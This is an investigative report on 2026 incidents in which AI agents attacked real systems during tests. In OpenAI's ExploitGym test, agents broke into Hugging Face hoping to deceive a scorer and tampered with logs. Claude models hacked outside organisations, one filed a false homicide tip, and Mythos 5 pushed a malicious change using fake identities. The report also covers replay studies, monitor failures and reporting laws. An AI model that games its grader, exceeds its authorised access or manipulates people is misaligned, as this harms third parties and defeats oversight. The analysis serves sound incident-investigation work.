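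Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days after shutting the agents out. The company reported the attack to law enforcement, advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution, and promised to contact any customers or partners whose data the attack affected. OpenAI disclosed the incident one day after it made the connection.

### Three sets of records

Investigators could draw on three large sets of records, made in different places and for different purposes.

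| Record | Size | What it shows | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's reconstruction | About 17,600 actions, in about 6,280 groups | What the agents did in the attack, and when | Which model was acting, and why |
| The agents' main message board | More than 70,000 messages and files | What the agents told and asked one another | The context of each message, and anything the agents sent by other routes |
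| OpenAI's transcripts | About 1,300 runs | What each agent did, read and wrote in its reasoning | The times of individual actions, and parts of many runs |

Hugging Face released its full account in late July. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, called it "extremely detailed". According to an excerpt in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company recovered the 17,600 actions from logs the agents had left on a code sandbox, a service for running programs in isolation. Much of the company's picture of the attack therefore came from the attackers' own logs. The recovered actions run from 9 to 13 July.

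The messages are hard to understand without the agents' transcripts. The first one on the main board was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The transcript of the agent that wrote it shows that it had concluded its task was impossible, because no other part of the program used the output of the flaw it was supposed to exploit, and that it wanted suggestions. Many of the files were also unreadable. Wijk and colleagues identified 5,855 and decoded 4,489, about three-quarters.

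During their first two visits to OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues had only a partial set of transcripts, and they thought "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a phase of a joint project. With the larger set, they learned that it was part of an agent's name, usually that of a second agent that had taken over the first agent's work. While active, that second agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

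### Estimating how much was missing

An investigator with 1,300 transcripts needs to know whether there should have been 1,400 or 5,000. Investigators could estimate this from the message board, because every message should also appear in the transcript of the agent that wrote it. If messages picked at random don't appear in any of the 1,300 transcripts, others are missing.

The first check showed that the investigators were missing most of the attackers' transcripts. OpenAI had initially supplied about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion's steps. Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and could trace only three of those to the supplied transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages on the attack and traced 25% of them. It estimated the true share at roughly 30% after allowing for matches that the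 search had missed.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule, supplying the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main board. Wijk and colleagues drew another 100 messages and had an AI agent search every transcript for each message.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent responsible, but not the action | 6 |
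| Found neither | 1 |

The set included the agents behind 99 of the 100 messages, so Wijk and colleagues concluded that it covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board. They could find the action itself for only 93 of the messages, so they estimated that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of activity.

With a sample of 100, the second figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The first is more certain. If authors in the set had written only 95% of all messages, they would have written 99 or more of the messages in a random sample of that size about 4% of the time.

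Both figures apply only to activity on the board. OpenAI's search would not have matched an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the main board, and tracing messages could not have shown that the search had missed it. The agents also communicated elsewhere, though Wijk and colleagues believe that only a small minority of the relevant messages were sent there.

Much of the missing activity disappeared when an agent's computing environment reset to an earlier state. The reset erased the latest part of the transcript and the agent's memory of it, but the agent's messages stayed on the board. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it had found messages it did not remember sending. Other transcripts ended too early. In one case, a message appeared on the board two hours after its author's transcript stopped.

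The transcripts also lacked the time of each action. OpenAI could supply only approximate start and end times for each run and said that it could not reconstruct the rest with the time and computing power available. Without times, nobody can tell which of two agents made a discovery and which copied it.

Wijk and colleagues estimated the missing times from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for instance in a reply from a website. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 200 of its transcript and 10:30 at step 260, the method would place step 220 at 10:10. To test the method, the investigators hid known times one by one and estimated them from the others. In about 139,000 trials, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes. However, the trials overstate the method's accuracy because known times tend to come in clusters. Where they were sparse, estimates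 could be hours off, and the worst error in the trials was about nine hours.

The records could also have been altered. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues therefore could not rule out late changes, though they thought significant ones unlikely. They found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small and obvious tests. OpenAI reported that none of the falsification attempts it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use.

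### From the agents' actions to their reasons

Early accounts assumed that the agents wanted the answers to the test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that they had broken in to steal solutions. This was a reasonable reading, since the agents had searched for and downloaded private files related to the tests.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how ExploitGym was scored. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without carrying out the required attack. But the research paper on ExploitGym had led them to believe that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked, so that they could deceive it.

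As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI had never implemented that check. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had. Much of the motive for the attack was therefore a false belief, which no log of the agents' actions could have revealed. Downloading a private file of test data looks the same in a log whether the agent is looking for the answers or the marking scheme, just as models A, B and C all gave the refused loan applicant a score of 588.

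To measure the agents' motives, Wijk and colleagues had AI agents examine the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack on the morning of 11 July, during the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could have more than one motive.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the scorer, its code or direct access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
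| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the program the agent was meant to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Of the 100 agents, 89 also had an interest in solutions or past attempts, so these figures alone support the older account nearly as well as the new one. When the AI agents doing the labeling chose one main reason for each, they classed about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or past attempts. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that these two motives were often hard to separate, because an agent might study a past attempt to learn how the scorer had treated it. They also had no time to check the labels carefully.

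The order of events is better evidence than the labels. The agents already had a method for producing flags by 9 July, and they broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Many were also convinced that their task had no legitimate solution. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

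The faithfulness experiments are a reason to be careful with what models write about their own motives, but the evidence here is stronger than a single chain of thought. The agents had to explain their plans to one another to work together, so the same concern with the scorer appears in messages that other agents acted on. The agents also wrote quite openly about cheating, and according to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought, which reduces the risk that training had taught these agents to hide their reasons.

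The two investigations still differ on the motive. OpenAI's report describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, even though OpenAI had reviewed drafts of the outside report before both came out on 26 August. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says that METR and Redwood explicitly rejected the idea that the agents had gone to Hugging Face for the answers. The motive matters for deciding how to prevent similar attacks. Guarding the answers more closely would have done little to stop agents that could already produce them, while removing impossible tasks from the test would address the reason so many agents looked for a way to cheat.

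### Using AI to read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average were three million, one person reading 250 words a minute would need almost a century of full-time work to read all 1,300. Wijk and colleagues therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. OpenAI provided the computing credits for this, worth about $400,000.

The AI agents went through the whole set twelve times, each time looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. They flagged passages, rated their importance and wrote up the results. The investigators then read selected passages themselves. The write-ups came to well over a thousand pages, too many for three people to check in the time they had.

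Some of the mistakes were serious. One AI agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

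GPT-5.6 Sol had itself powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. Having another developer's model review a sample of the same transcripts would have been a useful check on its judgement.

This weakens some findings more than others. When an AI agent reports that a message came from a particular step in a transcript, a person can check that step. A claim about an agent's main motive is harder to check because it is a judgement about a very long text, much of which the person would have to read. The completeness estimates are therefore more trustworthy than the table of motives.

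Hugging Face also used AI to analyse its records, and estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model. Running this model on its own computers also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Wijk and colleagues had similar trouble with OpenAI's filters until the company gave them access without the filters. An organisation that plans to investigate a cyberattack with AI needs to arrange beforehand for a model that it can use on real attack logs.

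### Why the investigators could not replay the attack

Investigators could have used replay to test the explanation. They could have given the research model an impossible task many times, telling it in half the runs that only the flag counted and in the other half that a scorer would read its transcript. If it had tried to break out much more often when told about the scorer, that would have shown that fear of the scorer was a cause of the behaviour and not just something the agents wrote about.

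Wijk and colleagues could not run this test because OpenAI had shut the model down, encrypted it and removed access even for its own researchers. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it also removed the most direct way to check the investigators' conclusions. The model is still in restricted storage, so OpenAI could allow the test later.

Even then, investigators could not replay the incident exactly. Each agent's choices depended partly on chance and on messages from hundreds of others, and OpenAI has since rebuilt or removed the systems the agents used. Investigators could still recreate the conditions on a smaller scale and count how often similar behaviour appeared.

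OpenAI ran one comparison of this kind, using a test it built to measure how often a model compromises other systems during ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's users get, which suggests that the test conditions mattered a great deal. OpenAI calls some of these experiments preliminary, and its report does not name the model tested.

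### The terms of access

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They could study events from 26 June to 13 July and answer seven agreed questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether the agents hid their actions. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whereas the law firm that Cruise hired interviewed 88 people. The investigators could request data from OpenAI but not retrieve it themselves.

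The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies, and the agents' compromise of OpenAI's systems after 13 July. The outside report therefore cannot establish why OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June, although that date was within the agreed period.

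OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased the rest. It also withheld some details of how the research model was trained and used. OpenAI commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

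Critics objected that the team was too small, the scope too narrow and the main model off limits. Some said a report could not be independent if the company under investigation could redact it and decide whether to invite the same people again. The investigators themselves disclosed that concern about future access influenced their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, because they knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from letting outsiders in.

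The investigators stand by their conclusions and point out that OpenAI answered questions readily, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and twice invited them back to fill gaps they had identified. METR took no payment for the work apart from the computing credits. The report calls the exercise "an excellent precedent" for outside investigations.

The report supports part of this defence. It contradicts OpenAI on the agents' motive and discloses that the company's first set of transcripts held only about 30% of the relevant activity. A company in full control of the report would probably not have allowed either. The critics have a stronger case about scope, because OpenAI had the final say over which questions to permit, and an investigator can answer those honestly while leaving others out. A public agency such as the NTSB does not need an invitation from the company it investigates.

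Even the agents' initial prompt is not fully public. Forlini noted that OpenAI's report omits it. Wijk and colleagues describe its main rule, that an agent must use only the specified flaw and would fail if it did anything else, but do not reproduce the text. The exact wording could matter because so much of what the agents did was an attempt to avoid failing for using the wrong method.

### What a full investigation would need

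In late July, shortly before the work at OpenAI began, METR listed what outsiders would need to find the root cause of such an incident. The Decoder summarised the list, so readers can compare what METR asked for with what the investigators got.

| What METR asked for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
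| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents ran | Transcripts with a bit over 90% of the activity on the main board in one week |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| AI searches of the training data for similar incidents | Nothing, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
| For the most thorough work, experiments that remove part of the training data to see what changes | Nothing, for the same reason |
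| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

The missing items mostly concern how the model came to behave as it did, and the public has only OpenAI's account of that. The company searched records of past training and found that cheating had increased during the runs that contributed to the research model. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program copied the original instead, and training rewarded it. Agents had also learned to pass each other messages through improvised channels. The rate of more serious messages, such as those sharing data the agents were not meant to share, rose sharply during one run.

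This explanation is plausible and unflattering to OpenAI. But the company chose which training runs to discuss and wrote the definitions of cheating and serious communication that its AI reviewers applied. Its chart of how often agents probed systems outside their task covers only "some part" of one run. An outsider would need the training records to check whether the rest of that run followed the same pattern.

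## Incidents in testing at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute: searching and replaying records

When OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its stored test runs for similar incidents. It found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations, the earliest in April. In the same month the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, caught one of these models acting against strangers during a test. In both cases the investigators, unlike the outsiders at OpenAI, could still run the model, and they used replays to test whether the reasons in the transcripts were the real ones.

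### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

All three of Anthropic's incidents happened in "capture-the-flag" tests, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told Claude in the instructions that it had no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environments.

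Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reading transcripts on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day, and had identified the three incidents by 24 July. It had reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and in six of them Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In four of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 accessed the systems of a company with the same name as the fictional target. On 27 July Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations. It was able to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the access.

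The transcripts already contained the evidence, because Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning in each of its four runs that the system it was attacking was real. Anthropic acknowledged that watching the logs during the tests would have helped expose the problem sooner, and that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

The count of six was also too low. In September Anthropic added a seventh run, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. To save time, the July review had relied on AI agents for the search, and the agents had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while gathering transcripts for METR to review.

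Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe. Finding the known incidents again is some evidence that the method works, but its designers already knew what those incidents looked like.

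### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose the July search had used a filter that caught every incident run but also flagged 1% of innocent runs. As far as Anthropic then knew, 141,000 of the 141,006 runs were innocent, so the filter would have flagged 1,410 of them along with the six incident runs. Only one in 236 flagged runs would have been an incident run. The incident runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours each. If a person needed one hour to judge each flagged run, checking them all would have taken about 35 weeks of full-time work.

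| False alarm rate | Innocent runs flagged | Share of flagged runs that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 141 | 4% |
| 0.01% | 14 | 30% |

A stricter filter leaves fewer transcripts to read but may miss real incidents. If it had an 80% chance of catching each transcript from a real incident, it would almost certainly find the Opus 4.7 incident, which left four transcripts. The other two incidents left one transcript each, so the filter would have a 36% chance of missing at least one of those two incidents.

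Reviewers can instead pass the flagged runs through a second filter. If it also had a 1% false alarm rate and its errors were independent of the first filter's, only about 14 wrongly flagged runs would remain. This would not be enough at the scale of the September search, because 1% of 9.2 million transcripts is 92,000.

Two filters that rely on the model's written reasoning may also make the same mistake. Anthropic's new monitors for stored transcripts read the chain of thought. When Anthropic tested them on the July incidents, it found that they would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model had persistently argued that its surroundings were simulated. A scan for public web addresses doesn't depend on what the model wrote about them.

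### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed some less serious cases. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

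The company judged the real-world impact "minimal". It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so readers can do little to check that judgement. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that in one case a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before that step.

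More is known about the Philadelphia case because the police spoke about it themselves. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a police site about unsolved murders, where the model filled out a form saying it might have information about a killing.

Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*). *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that the company took more than two months to discover the tip. If so, at least three-quarters of the delay passed before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip.

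The tip does not seem to have diverted police resources, according to an Engadget report that Mitchell also cites. But Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the police saying that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families". During those 81 days, a detective could have followed up the false lead without knowing that it came from a machine.

### How AISI caught its incident

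On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff received an alert about unusual data transfers from a test system. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The agent, which ran on Mythos 5, had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. This was a near miss, since the maintainer had refused the change and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

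Unlike Anthropic, AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, so that agents could download tools. It ran the test 122 times with seven models. Its staff reviewed the whole set with automated scans and expert reading, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Nine of those runs were among the 43 by Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms, and the tenth was by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Reviewing was much easier here than at Anthropic because there were few runs and failures were common among them. A filter with a 1% false alarm rate would have wrongly flagged about one of the other 112 runs.

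The alert came from AISI's general network monitoring, not from anything set up to watch the test. The agents' unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, and AISI accepts that purpose-built monitoring could have flagged or blocked them sooner. Even so, because staff were watching a network log, they noticed the behaviour in three days, while similar behaviour in Anthropic's transcripts had gone unread for months. The monitoring worked because the traffic looked odd, so it might have missed an agent that misused an ordinary website.

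| Incident | Happened | Found | Affected parties notified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | By 9 September |
| Three other break-ins by Claude models | April 2026 onwards | 24 July | From 27 July |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | More than two months later | 7 October |
| Actions during AISI's test | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | GitHub, which hosts the software project, before 4 August |

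Anthropic had stored transcripts of all four break-ins, but it found three only because another company's failure prompted it to look, and the fourth because an outside reviewer needed the files. It has since added a classifier that checks for such behavior during the run. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, if a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly obtains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

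### Testing whether Mythos 5 was simply mistaken

In July, Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to Claude's false belief that the real systems it attacked were part of the exercise. Claude had been told that everything was simulated, and it kept writing that this was so. On this account, the test set-up was more at fault than the model. By September the company had changed its mind, writing that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when the only evidence was what Claude had said it believed.

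Replays of the Mythos 5 incident were a large part of the reason. In that run, the model published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from chosen points in the transcript and changed the evidence in front of it. They did this many times and counted how often the model still acted outside the exercise. If a false belief had caused the attack, evidence against that belief should have made an attack less likely.

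At step 67, just before the model committed to publishing the package, the researchers added technical signs that the internet connection was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

They also checked whether the model could recognise the evidence. They showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the replies from the incident one at a time, without the rest of the transcript, and the copies judged 79% of them to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly read the evidence that way at about 1% of its steps. So it could recognise a real system, but something about the situation kept it from drawing that conclusion.

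The belief did affect the model's behavior, however. When the researchers inserted a line saying outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it. A reminder to stay within the task's limits also worked, but its effect faded quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read and in 40% if it had taken three more turns since. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that the model carried on partly because it had already started.

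Replaying the records led to a different conclusion for Opus 4.7. The model correctly identified its target as real but treated the company as part of the exercise, because it could reach the company from the test network and the name matched. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so this mistake was at least part of the cause.

A third model, which Anthropic uses only for internal research, had stopped its attack once it identified the target as real. In July the company cited this as a reason for cautious optimism about newer models. In most of the later replays, though, the same model kept attacking, so the original transcript, while accurate, probably recorded a lucky run.

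### AISI's replays

AISI asked the same question about its own incident, in which Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model attacked because it thought the maintainer was fictional.

A long-running agent eventually produces more text than a model can take in at once, so its software has the model summarise the work so far and continue from the summary. The researchers had the run summarised at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious change. They then inserted up to 16 statements into the summary, all suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. In some replays they let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program generated simulated replies from websites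 and tools so that nothing reached the internet. In others they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

With about four added statements, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. Yet when it resumed work, it attacked just as often as before, and even with all 16 statements it attacked in every replay. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 31%.

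These results rule out the simplest form of the excuse, that Mythos 5 attacked only because it lacked information showing the maintainer was real. It had that information and could state what followed from it, but attacked anyway. An explicit prohibition changed its behaviour far more than this information did.

Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was engaging in motivated reasoning, with its aim of finishing the task determining how it read the evidence. They identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. For instance, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Every invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas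 carelessness would probably have produced some errors in the other direction. Mythos 5 produced more of these arguments than any other model tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic.

Several things remain open:

- **What the model took to be true while it was attacking.** Its answer to a direct question may not match whatever guided its actions. The wording matters too. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between words and actions was clear in just three models.
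- **How far the replays resemble the incident.** They really were simulations, so a model that noticed this would have had some grounds for carrying on. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the experiment for this reason.
- **When the decision was made.** The replays began after the model had planned the attack, so they can't show why it chose that plan.
- **Where the tendency came from.** The researchers suspect training that rewards finishing tasks, but they lacked the training records to check. Anthropic has those records and could not find a single root cause.

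The results of the two sets of replays also appear to conflict, since one plain statement stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's replays and 16 did not in AISI's. The replays concerned different incidents, and the statements were in different places. Anthropic put its statement in the latest reply the model had received, before the model had committed to a course of action, while AISI's were in a summary of earlier work by an agent about to attack. Anthropic's experiment with reminders suggests that this placement could matter a great deal. Moving the same statement around within one transcript would settle whether it does.

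To find out whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 similar simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Anthropic's later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. But the newer Claude models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they reliably act as intended. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. The researchers could not tell whether the later models behave better in general or only when they think they are being tested. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the replies from its tools were fabricated.

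### METR's inquiry into Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic and AISI were each investigating a failure in their own tests. They worked closely together on the AISI incident, and a few researchers at each organization could read the unredacted transcripts. AISI has shared the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

In September, Anthropic announced METR's inquiry into the company's four break-ins. Its terms are broader than those of the OpenAI investigation, which had six days on site and seven agreed questions. The agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with the investigators. The plan Anthropic first described in July also allowed METR to run the models involved, so that it could repeat the replays instead of relying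 on Anthropic's account of them.

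## Laws on reporting AI failures, applied to the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI told the public and the European Union about the attack on Hugging Face, but it is unclear whether any law required it to. California's reporting law was in force in July 2026, but state officials said the attack fell below its threshold. Lawyers disagree about whether EU law required a report. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027, but they define reportable incidents in essentially the same way as California's, so they might not cover a similar attack either.

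### Who must report what

The EU AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as a bank's credit model. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show how they comply with Article 55, and the Code adds firmer deadlines. The American laws cover "frontier models", which California defines as general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations.

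| | EU Article 73 | EU Article 55 and the Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Who reports | Provider of a high-risk system | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| Recipient | National market surveillance authority | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
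| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief |
| Publicity | No automatic publication | No automatic publication | Exempt from public-records law; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Exempt from public-records law; anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
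| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The same | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The California terms come from the act itself, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, sets out New York's rules almost word for word. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police.

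Illinois's SB 315 resembles New York's law. It requires developers to report within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

A 3% fine on a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would be $600 million, while California could fine the same company at most $1 million for one unreported incident. California and New York fine only "large" developers, which in California means those with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that had trained a frontier model would have to report an incident but would face no fine under these acts for failing to do so.

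California and New York require an incident report to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. OpenAI could have met those requirements for the Hugging Face attack in a paragraph, without mentioning that its staff had noticed the agents' messages on 27 June and let the test continue. Article 55 also requires the provider to report possible corrective measures.

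Every recipient in the table is a public authority, so a developer could file its report on time without notifying the company attacked by its agents. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, might require the developer to notify that company.

### Why California did not require a report

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | Did the Hugging Face attack qualify? |
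|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this causes death or bodily injury | No, nobody was hurt |
| Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No, the harm was far too small |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury | No, nobody was hurt |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

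A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The agents that attacked Hugging Face carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and seem to have evaded OpenAI's control as well, so the attack fell outside this definition only because it did too little damage.

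That leaves deception. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through this part of the definition in July, before the full investigations came out. They found each element uncertain:

- **Deceptive techniques against the developer.** The agents had got around OpenAI's restrictions, but it was not yet public whether they had tried to hide this. In August, METR and Redwood reported that the agents had hoped to deceive an automated scorer. This makes deception easier to argue, although the scorer's check on their transcripts apparently never existed, and a lawyer could dispute whether a scorer counts as "monitoring".
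- **Outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour.** OpenAI was testing whether agents could attack a program through one specified flaw. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, it had not designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company, so they thought this element was arguably met.
- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** They considered this the hardest element to satisfy, because an attack with limited financial harm and no injuries is a long way from mass casualties.

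California officials decided that the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. That is a reasonable reading of the act, but it exposes a flaw in the drafting. A developer must already know whether an incident points to greater catastrophic risk before it has to report, and the state cannot judge that without the report. Arnold and Llerena make the same objection.

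SB 53 covers a developer's internal use of frontier models, and the reporting form includes a question about it, so the fact that OpenAI was only testing the models did not by itself exempt the incident from reporting. Large developers must also send California summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The state might have learned of the Hugging Face attack from one of these summaries, but only if OpenAI had assessed what the attack meant for that risk and mentioned the attack in the summary.

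The act also does little for an employee who wants to report such an incident. Its whistleblower protections cover staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must reasonably believe either that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger "resulting from a catastrophic risk". To qualify on the second ground, an OpenAI responder worried about the agents on 27 June would have had to reasonably believe that an improvised message board was linked to a risk of dozens of deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

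### Whether EU law required a report

DLA Piper (2025) quotes the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. An incident or malfunction of an AI system qualifies if it "directly or indirectly leads to" any of the following:

- someone's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
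- serious harm to property or the environment

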